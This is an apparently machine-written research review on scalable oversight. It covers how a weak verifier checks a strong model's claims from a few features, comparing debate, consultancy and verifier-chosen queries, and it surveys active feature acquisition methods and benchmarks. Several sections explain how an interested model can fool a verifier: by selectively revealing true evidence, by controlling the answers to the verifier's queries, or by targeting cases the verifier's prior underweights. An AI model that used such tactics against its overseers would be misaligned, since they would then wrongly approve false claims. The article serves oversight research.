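# Checking a stronger model's claims with few queries: evidence chosen to inform versus evidence chosen by opponents

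## The problem: a weak verifier, a strong model and a few pieces of evidence

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise a more capable AI system. Part of the difficulty is that the supervisor is less intelligent, but much of it is that the supervisor has less access and time. A model may have read a whole archive or every pixel of an enormous image, while the person who has to approve its conclusion can check only a few of the facts behind it, so the outcome depends heavily on which facts those are. The same problem arises without AI when a doctor decides which test to order next, or a defence lawyer decides which documents to show a jury. Statisticians and economists had worked out a good deal of the theory before AI researchers took it up.

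In the simplest form of the problem, an input has *n* features, such as the pixels of an image or the results of medical tests. A strong model sees all of them and states a class ("this digit is a 7") or makes some other claim. A verifier, which the debate literature calls the judge, sees only *k* of them, its budget, and must accept or reject the claim. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, and they ran a first experiment in roughly this form. They had no system much smarter than its supervisors to test, so they instead gave the agents more information than the judge. The agents saw a whole handwritten digit, and the judge saw four or six of its pixels. The budget can also be counted in bits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how few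 bits of a debate's transcript a verifier can inspect and still decide the debate correctly.

Most of this work assumes that nobody can fake a feature. If the verifier sees that a pixel is dark, it is dark. Irving and colleagues treat this as a precondition, since two agents cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever uncovers the coin. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), which models the pixel game mathematically, gives a reason to expect the assumption to hold. Lying about a feature is a losing move if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. But true features can still mislead. Four dark pixels from the lower loop of an 8 fit a 6 just as well, and an agent that wants the verifier to believe "6" will reveal those four.

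### Who picks the evidence

Call whoever decides which features the verifier sees the selector. The main candidates are:

- chance, which draws *k* features at random;
- the verifier, which can choose each query in the light of the answers so far;
- a helper, which sees everything and shares the verifier's goal of a correct verdict;
- an advocate, which commits to an answer and gains if the verifier accepts it, true or not (the debate literature calls this procedure consultancy);
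- two opponents with opposed interests, who take turns to reveal features (debate).

Selection is cooperative when the verifier or a helper chooses the evidence. It is adversarial when two opponents choose it, because at least one of them may gain from a wrong verdict. A lone advocate is harder to classify, because it helps the verifier when its answer is true but works against the verifier when its answer is false.

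How the advocate gets its answer also matters. In the usual version of consultancy, the experimenter assigns it one at random. The post *Open consultancy* argues that even an AI that may be scheming can be allowed to choose its own side, as long as training pushes it to produce the most convincing answer and justification it can. Whether that works depends on the truth being easier to make convincing, which a small example shows is the case in some situations but not others.

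### Ten hidden bits

The verifier's prior is the probability it gives the claim before seeing any evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Entropy measures how unsure the verifier is. For a claim with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*), which is 1 when the verifier thinks true and false are equally likely (*p* = 1/2) and 0 when it is certain.

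Suppose there are ten hidden bits, of which six are ones if the claim is true and four are ones if it is false. Both cases are equally likely, and the verifier sees three of the bits.

With a random draw, there are 120 ways to pick three positions out of ten. If the claim is true, 20 of those ways give three ones, a probability of 1/6. If it is false, only 4 do, a probability of 1/30. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, and a verifier that sees three ones should raise its belief from 1/2 to 5/6. The other outcomes work the same way:

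| Ones among the three bits | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/30 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 3/10 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A verifier that accepts whenever it sees at least two ones is right two times in three. Drawing three ones reduces the entropy from 1 to 0.65. Random draws are not chosen to mislead, but most are mixed and give the verifier little information, so on average the entropy only falls to about 0.89.

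If an advocate for the claim picks the bits instead, it will show three ones whether the claim is true or false, since even a false claim leaves four ones to choose from. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the verifier's belief should stay at 1/2. A verifier that mistakes the advocate's choice for a random draw raises its belief to 5/6 every time and accepts every claim, though it is right only half the time. A verifier that knows the advocate chose the bits is no more accurate if it has to guess, but it knows that it is guessing and can refuse to approve anything or ask for a larger budget.

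With a larger budget of five bits, the advocate can show five ones if the claim is true, but at best four ones and a zero if it is false. A verifier that accounts for this selection can accept on five ones, reject on anything less, and never make a mistake. With five random bits, it would be right only about 74% of the time. Evidence selected by an interested party can therefore be more informative than a random draw, provided the verifier interprets it correctly. A verifier that treats four ones and a zero as a random draw computes a likelihood ratio of 10 and assigns the false claim a probability of 10/11, even though the same bits, when chosen by an advocate, show that the claim is false.

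In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study whether the best results picked from a larger pool inform a decision maker more or less than the same amount of random data. They find that this depends on the shape of the data's distribution, and that selection always helps for some families of distributions and always harms for others.

With a budget of three bits, the verifier gains nothing from choosing its own positions, because they all look the same until it reads them. A helper can show three ones when the claim is true and three zeros when it is false, so the verifier is always right. Two opponents who can only reveal bits don't help the verifier here. If the claim's supporter has two turns and its critic has one, the verifier sees two ones and a zero whether the claim is true or false.

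### The selection rule is part of the evidence

Chance might have drawn the same three ones that the advocate chose, but the right conclusion would then be different. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads, he writes, "could be almost anything". If the speaker chose those three flips before looking, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 8/9. If the speaker's rule was to name every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17.

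A verifier can take a revealed fact at face value if and only if the selector is equally likely to reveal that fact in every possible world where it holds. Grünwald and Halpern set out this theorem, due to Gill, van der Laan and Robins, in *Updating Probabilities*. Statisticians call the condition "coarsening at random". Take the fact that bits 2, 5 and 7 are all ones. A random draw lands on those positions with probability 1/120 whatever the other bits are, so the condition holds and 5/6 is right. An advocate who picks three bits at random from those that are ones lands on them with probability 1/20 if there are six ones and 1/4 if there are four. The advocate is therefore five times as likely to show these three bits when the claim is false, which exactly cancels the likelihood ratio of 5.

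(The advocate has to pick at random for this to come out so neatly. If it always revealed the first three ones from the left, their positions would leak information about how many ones there are.)

The condition fails easily. Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds for every selection rule only if the facts that a selector might reveal never overlap, and they do overlap when the selector can choose between several true facts. The Monty Hall puzzle is a famous example. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, because the host would never have opened the door with the car. A contestant who updates only on the goat misses this and concludes that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car.

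### Two kinds of accuracy

So far the measure has been verifier accuracy, meaning how often the verifier reaches the right verdict. But in AI oversight the verdict often matters mainly as a training signal. The strong model learns to give whatever answers earn approval, and people later use its answers without running the whole procedure. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the agents need only state their answers, without a debate. The relevant measure is then answer accuracy, meaning how often the answer the strong model commits to is correct. Kovařík and Carey likewise propose judging a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

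Either verifier accuracy or answer accuracy can be higher than the other. If a coin toss decides which side the advocate argues in the example with ten bits and a budget of five, its answers are right half the time. A verifier that knows the advocate's side still gets every case right, because an advocate for the false side always runs out of supporting bits. Verifier accuracy is therefore 100%, while answer accuracy is 50%. Now suppose the advocate chooses its side and the verifier naively treats all the evidence as a random draw. Arguing for the truth makes this verifier certain, while arguing for the falsehood raises its confidence only to 10/11, so an advocate that maximizes the verifier's confidence tells the truth every time. With a budget of three, the advocate can raise that confidence to at most 5/6 for either side, so it no longer has an incentive to tell the truth.

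*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up to the 2018 pixel experiment, measured a large gap in the opposite direction. Its verifier saw 4 of the 36 cells of a handwritten digit and named the digit without hearing the agents' claims. In one form of two-turn debate, the verifier was right on 58.4% of images, while the first agent's committed answer was right on 93.8%. The verifier's accuracy alone would therefore make this debate look like a failure. Under the scoring rule used there, the second agent's best reply to a strong answer was often to name the same digit. Neither agent then had an incentive to show the verifier any particular cells, so the evidence was poor even though the answer was good.

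Which measure to report depends partly on the purpose. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models to compare debate and consultancy, and scored the judge's answers. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, someone replying on their behalf defended this choice by explaining that they wanted to know what kind of feedback the consultant would get in training. The same person agreed that the consultant's own accuracy is the better measure of how the consultant performs.

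### What the comparison depends on

As the ten bits show, no ranking of the selectors holds in general. Much depends on what the verifier knows about the selector. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the parties' preferences may not need competition between them to learn all the relevant facts. For an unsophisticated or badly informed decision maker, competition is not generally enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A verifier may also know that someone selected the evidence but not know what rule they used. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update in such cases, where taking the evidence at face value gives the wrong answer and a full model of the selection is hard to obtain.

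A receiver who knows how evidence was selected may still not adjust for it enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender saw *N* signals about a hidden state and could show a receiver up to *K* of them. The sender could not fabricate signals, and gained from a high guess by the receiver. Everyone knew both *N* and *K*. One of the six treatments had *N* = 10 and *K* = 3, as in the example above, though with noisier evidence. Receivers became more sceptical as *N* grew, so they understood that they were seeing a selection. But their guesses were still too high in every treatment, and they made larger mistakes with selected evidence than with unselected evidence.

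Artificial verifiers raise the same issue more sharply. Irving and colleagues trained their judge on random pixels and then froze it, arguing that training it alongside the agents would assume access to the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* responds that such a frozen verifier is close to optimal for random evidence but systematically exploitable on chosen evidence, so a test that uses it can't separate the merits of the procedure from the effects of not training the verifier on it. Both points seem partly right, and results from frozen and trained verifiers need to be interpreted separately.

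Finally, the problem depends on what the agents may do besides revealing features. If they can also make statements about the hidden features, the ten-bit problem becomes easy with two opponents. An advocate for a false claim who has to write out all ten bits must get at least two wrong. Its opponent can point to one of these, and the verifier needs to check only that bit.

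## The verifier chooses its own queries by expected information gain

If the verifier picks its own queries, nobody with a stake in the verdict influences the selection. But the verifier has to judge which facts are worth looking at before it has seen them. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, gave statisticians a way to do this. He borrowed Shannon's entropy from communication theory and measured an experiment by how much it lowers the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs. He meant the measure for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". This limits the measure's use for a verifier, which has to reach a decision.

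Bayesian experimental design turns the measure into a method. The experimenter starts with a prior *p*(θ) over some unknown quantity θ and a model of the result *y* that each possible experiment ξ would produce for each value of θ. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the experimenter averages over the results that the model predicts. The expected information gain is

EIG(ξ) = H[*p*(θ)] − E H[*p*(θ | *y*, ξ)],

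where H is entropy and E is the average over *y*. The best experiment is the one with the highest value. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) reaches the same quantity by a different route. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The expected information gain is then the amount by which the forecaster expects its score to improve after seeing the result.

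When experiments are run one after another, the experimenter can use earlier results to choose the next one. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in their review of the field, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, that this usually works better than fixing all the experiments at the start.

### Scoring, asking and stopping

Active feature acquisition applies the same idea to a single input, with each hidden feature as a possible experiment. Write *y* for the class, x_S for the values of the features seen so far, and c_a for the cost of looking at feature *a*. All the one-step methods that Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, compare choose the feature with the largest value of

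I(y; x_a | x_S) / c_a, where I(y; x_a | x_S) = H(y | x_S) − E[H(y | x_S, x_a)].

The first entropy is how unsure the verifier is now, and the second is how unsure it expects to be after seeing feature *a*. The verifier then runs a loop:

1. Update the class probabilities on everything seen so far.
2. Score each unseen feature that the remaining budget can pay for.
3. Look at the feature with the highest score.
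4. Go back to the first step, or stop and name the most probable class.

An image might be a 7 (probability 0.4), a 1 (0.3) or a 9 (0.3). The verifier can choose between two queries that use equal resources. Query A tests whether the digit is a 1 and is always right. Query B tests whether it is a 7 and is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the digit.

The verifier starts with 1.57 bits of entropy. Query A has a 0.3 chance of revealing a 1, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise the digit is a 7 with probability 4/7 or a 9 with probability 3/7, which leaves 0.99 bits. The expected entropy after A is 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.69 bits, so A's expected gain is 0.88 bits. The same calculation gives 0.51 bits for B, so the verifier asks A first. If the answer is "not a 1", B's expected gain becomes 0.52 bits, and its answer will move the probability of a 7 to either 0.92 or 0.13.

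If A cost twice as much as B, it would score only 0.44 per unit of cost, and the verifier would start with B.

Bingham (2026) proves in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* that the step-by-step gains add up, in expectation, to the information that the full record of queries and answers gives about the class. In the example, the verifier expects 0.88 bits from A and 0.7 × 0.52 bits from B, for a total of 1.25 of the 1.57 bits.

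Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, describe three stopping rules: stop when the budget runs out, when the entropy falls below a threshold, or when no remaining feature offers enough information per unit of cost. They also prove that the best policy that meets a budget on average beats the best policy that must meet it in every case. In their example, no number of tests would settle a patient's condition, so it's better to stop early and spend the money on other patients. The 2018 pixel experiment used the first rule, with the same number of pixels for every digit, easy or hard.

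### Why the verifier can take its own evidence at face value

The previous section showed that three ones chosen by an advocate mean something different from three ones drawn by chance. A verifier that chooses its own queries avoids this problem because each choice depends only on what it has already seen. Its choice of feature therefore gives it no new information about the hidden features. This satisfies the "coarsening at random" condition, so ordinary Bayesian updating gives the right answer.

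Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, prove the matching result for classifiers, which is that the classifier that minimizes the expected loss is *p*(y | x_S) for every selection policy. The proof requires that the policy has not seen the remaining features or the true class, so it covers a verifier that chooses its own queries but not a helper or an advocate who can see the whole input.

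This also weakens the objection to frozen verifiers. In principle, a verifier trained on random sets of features is already the right one for the features it chooses itself, though real networks only approximate this. Schütz and colleagues observe that training the classifier together with the selection policy can improve performance, and they score every method with a separate classifier to avoid mistaking a better classifier for a better choice of features.

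### Two ways to estimate the score

The verifier can calculate every score exactly with three digits and two queries, but not with 784 pixels, because it would need the probability of every value of every hidden pixel given every possible set of visible pixels.

One solution is to learn a model of the features. *EDDI* (Ma, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2018) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a short hidden code and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. An ordinary autoencoder needs a complete input, but EDDI's encoder uses only the visible features. It turns each one into a vector that records which feature it is and its value, then pools the vectors, for instance by adding them. The pooled vector has the same size however many features are visible, so a single network can handle any subset.

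To score a hidden feature, EDDI draws a code that fits what the verifier has seen and decodes it into a plausible value for that feature. It then calculates how far this value would shift the beliefs about the target, and averages the shift over many draws. It measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average divergence is the expected information gain. EDDI approximates this calculation by comparing distributions over the codes instead, where the divergences often have simple formulas.

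Covert and colleagues object that accurate models of this kind are hard to train, especially when some features are numbers and others are categories, and that scoring is slow because the verifier has to simulate each candidate at each step. Their method, which later papers call GDFS, skips the simulation and trains a network to select the best next feature. Each training step takes an example with a known class and hides most of its features. The selection network picks one more feature to reveal, and the classifier makes a prediction. The training step then updates both networks to reduce the classifier's loss. With an optimal classifier, revealing the feature with the highest information gain minimizes this loss, so the selection network can learn to pick that feature without calculating information gain.

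Gadgil and colleagues' method, DIME, predicts the information gain from each feature, so the verifier can judge whether a feature is worth querying. A network that only selects the best feature doesn't provide this estimate. DIME reveals a feature, records how much the classifier's loss falls, and trains a second network to predict that decrease.

Query B shows why this works. Before the query, the classifier gives 7 a probability of 0.4. If the digit is a 7 and B answers correctly, the probability rises to 0.86 and the loss falls by 1.10 bits. If B errs, the probability drops to 0.07 and the loss rises by 2.54 bits. The change in loss in a single case is therefore a noisy estimate of B's value, and sometimes has the wrong sign. But averaged over all digits and all of B's possible answers, the loss falls by 0.51 bits, which is B's information gain. Gadgil and colleagues prove that the average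 fall in loss equals the information gain if the classifier is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If the classifier is not optimal, the estimates can be off.

GDFS and DIME need training examples with known classes, and EDDI needs examples that include the target. This is a minor problem for handwritten digits, but it may be the main difficulty in scalable oversight, because the verifier needs help on the questions where reliable answers are scarce.

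### How good is the greedy choice?

The loop is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next query and ignores what might follow. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, found conditions under which this costs little. Let *f* be any measure of how useful the evidence is, and let Δ(*a* | ψ) be the expected increase in *f* from looking at feature *a* after the observations ψ. The conditions are:

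- Δ(*a* | ψ) is never negative, so another look never hurts on average (adaptive monotonicity);
- Δ(*a* | ψ) ≥ Δ(*a* | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and possibly more, so a query is never worth more later than it was earlier (adaptive submodularity).

If both hold, a greedy verifier with *k* queries achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best strategy achieves with *k* queries, even if that strategy plans every step in advance for every possible answer. With 2*k* queries, the greedy verifier achieves at least 86% of what the best strategy achieves with *k*. The guarantee extends to features with unequal costs if the verifier chooses them by benefit divided by cost.

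If each hypothesis determines the answer to every query, one measure that meets the conditions is the total probability of the hypotheses that the evidence has ruled out. This applies, for example, to a doctor who orders error-free tests to eliminate possible illnesses.

Information gain about a class does not always meet the conditions. The second condition already fails in the example of the three digits, where B gives 0.512 bits at the start and 0.522 bits after A returns "not a 1". That result leaves 7 and 9 almost equally likely, which is when a test that separates them helps most. The failure is small here, but it is total in Bingham's example of a class that is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Either bit alone gives no information about the class, but the two together determine it. A greedy verifier therefore scores both queries at zero and has no reason to ask either (the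 next section covers planning ahead).

Weaker guarantees hold if the features are independent of each other once the class is known. Bingham shows that information gain then has diminishing returns on average. In the digit example, B gives 0.51 bits at the start but only 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.37 bits after A, averaged over A's answers. *BALAR* (2026), which describes an agent that chooses which question to ask which user, proves under the same condition that greedy choice gains at least 63% as much information as the best fixed set of queries. A fixed set is an easier standard to meet than the best adaptive strategy.

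*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) measures how far a problem departs from adaptive submodularity and uses this to prove guarantees for a much wider class of problems, including adaptive feature selection. Bingham uses a related ratio γ for fixed sets of features with equal costs, which compares the sum of what the features contribute one at a time with what they contribute together. The guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ). If the class is replaced by the sum of two independent normal variables and some noise, all with the same variance, γ is about 0.74 and the guarantee is 52%. For the two random bits, γ is 0, so there is no guarantee.

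These guarantees give little assurance for images, because neighbouring pixels share the slant and thickness of the stroke and so depend on each other even when the digit is known. The guarantees also concern information, which is only indirectly related to accuracy. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the verifier gains exactly 63% of the one bit at stake. If it is equally sure after every possible answer, it will still be wrong about 7% of the time. The case for greedy choice rests mostly on its performance in experiments. DIME, for instance, classified over 90% of handwritten digits correctly from an average of about ten pixels.

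### Checking a claim is a different question from finding the class

So far the verifier has chosen queries to identify the digit. In oversight, a strong model has already given an answer, and the verifier only needs to determine whether that answer is right. This can change which query is best.

Suppose the strong model's claim is that the digit is a 7, with the same probabilities and queries as before. We treat the claim itself as uninformative to keep the numbers comparable. The claim is true with probability 0.4, so the verifier has 0.97 bits of entropy about it. If A reveals a 1, the claim is false and no uncertainty remains. With probability 0.7, A doesn't reveal a 1, and the claim is then true with probability 4/7, which leaves the verifier slightly less sure than at the start. A therefore provides only 0.28 bits about the claim on average. B still provides 0.51 bits because everything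 it reveals concerns whether the digit is a 7.

| Query | Gain about the class | Gain about the claim | Correct when naming the digit | Correct when judging the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| A (detects a 1) | 0.88 bits | 0.28 bits | 70% | 70% |
| B (detects a 7, errs 10% of the time) | 0.51 bits | 0.51 bits | 63% | 90% |

A is better for naming the digit, but B is much better for judging the claim. 0.60 bits of A's gain go towards telling a 1 from a 9, which doesn't help a verifier that only has to accept or reject "7". The waste can be larger when there are more classes. If all ten digits are equally likely, the verifier has 3.32 bits of entropy about the class but only 0.47 about whether it is a 7. The other 2.85 bits are about which of the remaining nine digits it might be.

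Rainforth and colleagues point out that expected information gain can be defined for almost any quantity of interest, so the verifier can replace the class in the formula with the truth of the claim. EDDI already takes a chosen set of target variables. DIME can take extra information available before the first query, such as a patient's age, and could take the strong model's claim in the same way. Its network would then need to train on examples of that model's right and wrong claims. An off-the-shelf method trained to find the class could still check claims, but it would tend to query A.

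A verifier with one query left before its verdict could score each query by how much it raises the probability of a correct verdict, instead of by information gain about the claim. Suppose the claim is true with probability 0.95. Query B would gain 0.12 bits, but if the answer were "not a 7", the claim would still be true with probability 0.68. The verifier would accept the claim either way, so a single use of B can't improve the verdict. B could still be worthwhile as a first step, because if the verifier can repeat it with independent errors, two negative answers bring the probability down to 0.19. Vassend (2017), in *Goals and the Informativeness of Prior Probabilities*, argues that no single measure of informativeness suits every purpose, because finding out what is true requires a different measure from choosing between actions. Lindley's measure is for finding out what is true, but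 a verifier on its last query has to choose between accepting and rejecting the claim.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Each query's score is a prediction about evidence the verifier hasn't seen. Rainforth and colleagues accept that the method therefore depends on how well the verifier's model matches reality, and that simpler rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

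Suppose the verifier has a third query, C, which it believes detects a 7 with a 1% error rate. Perhaps that was true of the printed digits it trained on, but on these handwritten ones C is no better than a coin toss. The verifier scores C at 0.89 bits, well above B's 0.51, and asks it first. If the answer is "7", the verifier raises its belief in the claim from 0.4 to 0.985. It will probably stop there, since it expects almost no information from further queries. Its verdicts are right 50% of the time, which is worse than the 60% it would get by rejecting every claim.

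The rule tends to find such errors because it picks the highest-scoring feature, and an overestimated feature is more likely to score highest. Random selection wastes most of its queries, but it doesn't favour the features that the verifier overestimates. If one pixel in 784 is misleading in this way, four random pixels will include it about once in 200 images, whereas a verifier that overestimates it enough will query it every time.

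Golovin and Krause show that small errors in the prior do limited damage when their conditions hold. If the verifier's prior probabilities are never more than *d* times or less than *c* times the true ones, the guarantee falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − e^(−*c*/*d*). With *d*/*c* = 2, it falls from 63% to 39%. The bound depends on ratios, so it doesn't protect a verifier that assigns almost zero probability to something that does happen.

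The evidence must also stay the same whether or not the verifier asks about it, as pixels and documents in an archive that nobody can edit do. Golovin and Krause note that their theory doesn't directly cover cases where making a selection changes the hidden state. The problem is more serious for oversight when the verifier can't look for itself and has to query the strong model. If the model chooses B's answer to support its own claim, the answer will always be "7". The verifier will still compute a gain of 0.51 bits and raise its belief to 0.86 each time, though it has learned nothing, because the formula assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on who answers. Choosing its own queries therefore protects the verifier only if no interested party controls the answers.

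### Designing for the worst case

Expected information gain is an average over the verifier's prior, so it gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose the digit is instead a 7 with probability 0.4, a 1 with probability 0.57 and a 9 with probability 0.03. Query A now gives 0.81 bits about the claim "7" and B still gives 0.51, so the verifier chooses A and accepts the claim unless A reveals a 1. It is right 97% of the time, compared with 90% for B, but it wrongly accepts "7" every time the digit is a 9. With B, it is right 90% of the time whatever the digit is.

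Worst-case design would choose B. It judges a set of queries by how well they do in the least favourable situation, as if an opponent had picked the situation after seeing the queries. In Krause and colleagues' 2008 work on robust observation selection, the opponent picks the worst of several possible objectives. Greedy choice can fail badly here because, if each query helps with only one objective, no single query improves the worst one, and all of them score zero at the first step. Their algorithm avoids this failure by allowing somewhat more observations than the original budget. Golovin and Krause similarly define a strategy's worst-case cost as the number of queries it needs when an adversary picks the hidden values.

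The opponent in these problems is a way to choose robust queries. It picks the situation the verifier will face, but the verifier still decides where to look and sees real evidence there. This protection lowers accuracy here by seven percentage points on average, and how much accuracy to give up depends on whether anyone is likely to act as the opponent. A strong model that is rewarded for each accepted claim and can choose which claims to make has an incentive to look for the 9s.

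## Planning ahead, and what benchmarks of verifier-chosen queries show

The greedy rule scores a query by what its answer would reveal about the class or the claim. Some queries reveal nothing about either but show where to look next. Suppose one of five folders holds a document that settles whether a claim is true, the other four hold nothing relevant, and an index lists which folder has the document. The claim is as likely to be true as false. The verifier can make two queries, each of which either reads the index or opens a folder.

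Opening a folder gains 0.2 bits on average, because it has a one in five chance of revealing whether the claim is true. Reading the index gains nothing, since the document's location is unrelated to whether the claim is true. A greedy verifier therefore opens two folders. It finds the document 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it is right 70% of the time. A verifier that reads the index first can then open the folder containing the document, so it is always right.

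To find this plan, the verifier has to value a query by the later choices it makes possible. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, write this as a recursion. Let V₀(x_S) be the expected loss if the verifier stops now, having seen x_S. If it can make up to *h* more queries, the lowest expected cost it can achieve is

V_h(x_S) = min{ V₀(x_S), min over *a* of [ α c_a + E V_{h−1}(x_S, x_a) ] },

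where α sets how heavily the cost c_a counts against accuracy, and E averages over the values that *a* might take. A greedy verifier uses *h* = 1 at every step. In the example, let queries be free and let the loss be the probability of a wrong verdict, which starts at 0.5. With *h* = 1, a folder lowers it to 0.4 and the index leaves it at 0.5. With *h* = 2, starting with a folder lowers it to 0.3 and starting with the index lowers it to 0.

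The recursion is easy to solve for five folders but not for 784 pixels, because the verifier might have seen any of 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels, each with many possible values. Practical planners therefore have to approximate the solution.

### A dataset that defeats the greedy rule

Schütz and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, CUBE-NM, around this difficulty. Each input belongs to one of eight classes and has *n_c* blocks of ten features, but only one block is active. A separate context feature gives the number of the active block and carries no information about the class. In the version without noise, three features in the active block are 0 or 1, and their positions and values identify the class. All other features in the blocks are 0.5.

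If there is more than one block, the best policy queries the context first and then the seventh feature of the active block, which is 1 for one class, 0 for two classes and 0.5 for the other five. After that, one class needs no further query, four need one more and three need two more. The average within the block is (1 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 3)/8 = 2.25 features, or 3.25 with the context.

The greedy rule scores the context at zero and starts with a feature from some block. If that feature is 0.5, either the block is inactive or the class has a 0.5 in that position, so the verifier tries the same position in another block. Let *p* be the probability that the active block has a zero or a one in that position. Settling this single position takes

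*p*(*n_c* + 1)/2 + (1 − *p*)*n_c*

queries on average. For the first position, *p* is 3/8. With five blocks, the verifier therefore spends 4.25 queries on one position, which is already more than the best policy needs to find the class. Schütz and colleagues add up the later stages and get a total of 13(2*n_c* + 1)/16. This is 2.44 for one block, where the greedy rule is nearly optimal, 5.69 for three blocks and 8.94 for five. The best policy needs 3.25 however many extra blocks there are.

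For five blocks, the formula slightly overstates the number of queries the greedy rule needs. The proof assumes that the rule never queries the context, but the context's score is zero only at the start. Suppose two classes remain, and the verifier has found 0.5 in two of the five blocks at a position that would tell the classes apart. Querying the context then gains 0.204 bits, while querying the next block feature gains only 0.199, so the greedy rule queries the context. This lowers the average by about 0.2 queries, which barely affects the comparison.

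### Two ways to approximate a plan

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The system makes a series of queries, gives its answer, and receives a reward that depends on the answer and the cost of the queries. It then has to work out which queries contributed to the reward. Some methods make this easier by also rewarding each query separately. OL, for example, rewards each query for how far it shifts the classifier's probabilities per unit of cost. Schütz and colleagues warn that such rewards can push the policy back towards greedy choices.

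AACO plans ahead without reinforcement learning. It finds training examples that resemble what the verifier has seen so far, and uses them to estimate how well different sets of hidden features would predict the class. It picks the set with the lowest expected loss plus cost, reveals one feature from it, and starts again. But it scores each set as if the verifier had to commit to the whole set in advance. In the folder example, the index plus folder 3 therefore scores no better than folder 3 alone, because the verifier can't use the index to change folders. For the same reason, AACO never selects the context first in CUBE-NM.

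### What AFABench found

Schütz and colleagues created CUBE-NM for AFABench, a benchmark that compares these planners with greedy methods and with methods that use the same features for every input. The benchmark's data include medical records, a bank's marketing records, particle physics measurements, handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In the two image datasets, each of the 784 pixels is a feature.

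The benchmark has two settings. With a fixed budget, every input gets the same number of features. With a soft budget, the method can stop early on easy inputs and use more features on hard ones. In the main results, the same classifier scores every method. It had already been trained on random subsets of features, so it is a frozen verifier. The results are averages over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

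The greedy methods from the previous section, GDFS, DIME and EDDI, were often among the best. With soft budgets, planning had a clear advantage on CUBE-NM, Fashion-MNIST and data from an HIV drug trial, and AACO did well on all three. The reinforcement learning methods mostly fell short of AACO, and the results of many varied widely between runs. On CUBE-NM, OL usually learned to query the context, though not always first, and it did best at small fixed budgets. Another reinforcement learning method, JAFA, never queried the context.

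Planning helped less with fixed budgets. Schütz and colleagues suggest this is because the best plan for some inputs may need more features than the budget allows, while a budget large enough for those inputs also lets greedy choice work well.

A fixed set of features was among the best choices for predicting diabetes, deaths in intensive care and the bank's marketing results. Choosing features case by case helped much more on Fashion-MNIST and the HIV data. Adaptive queries are therefore worthwhile only if different cases need different evidence; otherwise, a checklist may do as well.

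EDDI usually chose better features when it scored them with the shared classifier instead of its built-in one, so a better classifier improved the choice of evidence as well as the final answer. In a dataset where ten features had equally informative copies at twice the price, OL was the only one of four methods that consistently avoided the copies.

### Newer planners

Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, who also worked on AFABench, propose a planner called NM-PPG. Its training examples are complete, so the training procedure can work out what any choice would have revealed. However, each choice is all or nothing, so the usual training methods have no gradual change to follow. NM-PPG reveals whole features when it runs, but treats each choice as a weighted mixture of features when it calculates how to adjust the policy. This lets it trace the final loss back through every earlier choice.

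They scored methods by the area under the curve of performance against cost, where higher is better. With fixed budgets, the results included:

| Data | NM-PPG (planning) | GDFS (greedy) | GSMRL (reinforcement learning) | AACO (fixed-set planning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four synthetic datasets, average | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.664 | 0.443 |
| Eight real datasets, average | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.629 |
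| MNIST | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.692 | 0.681 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

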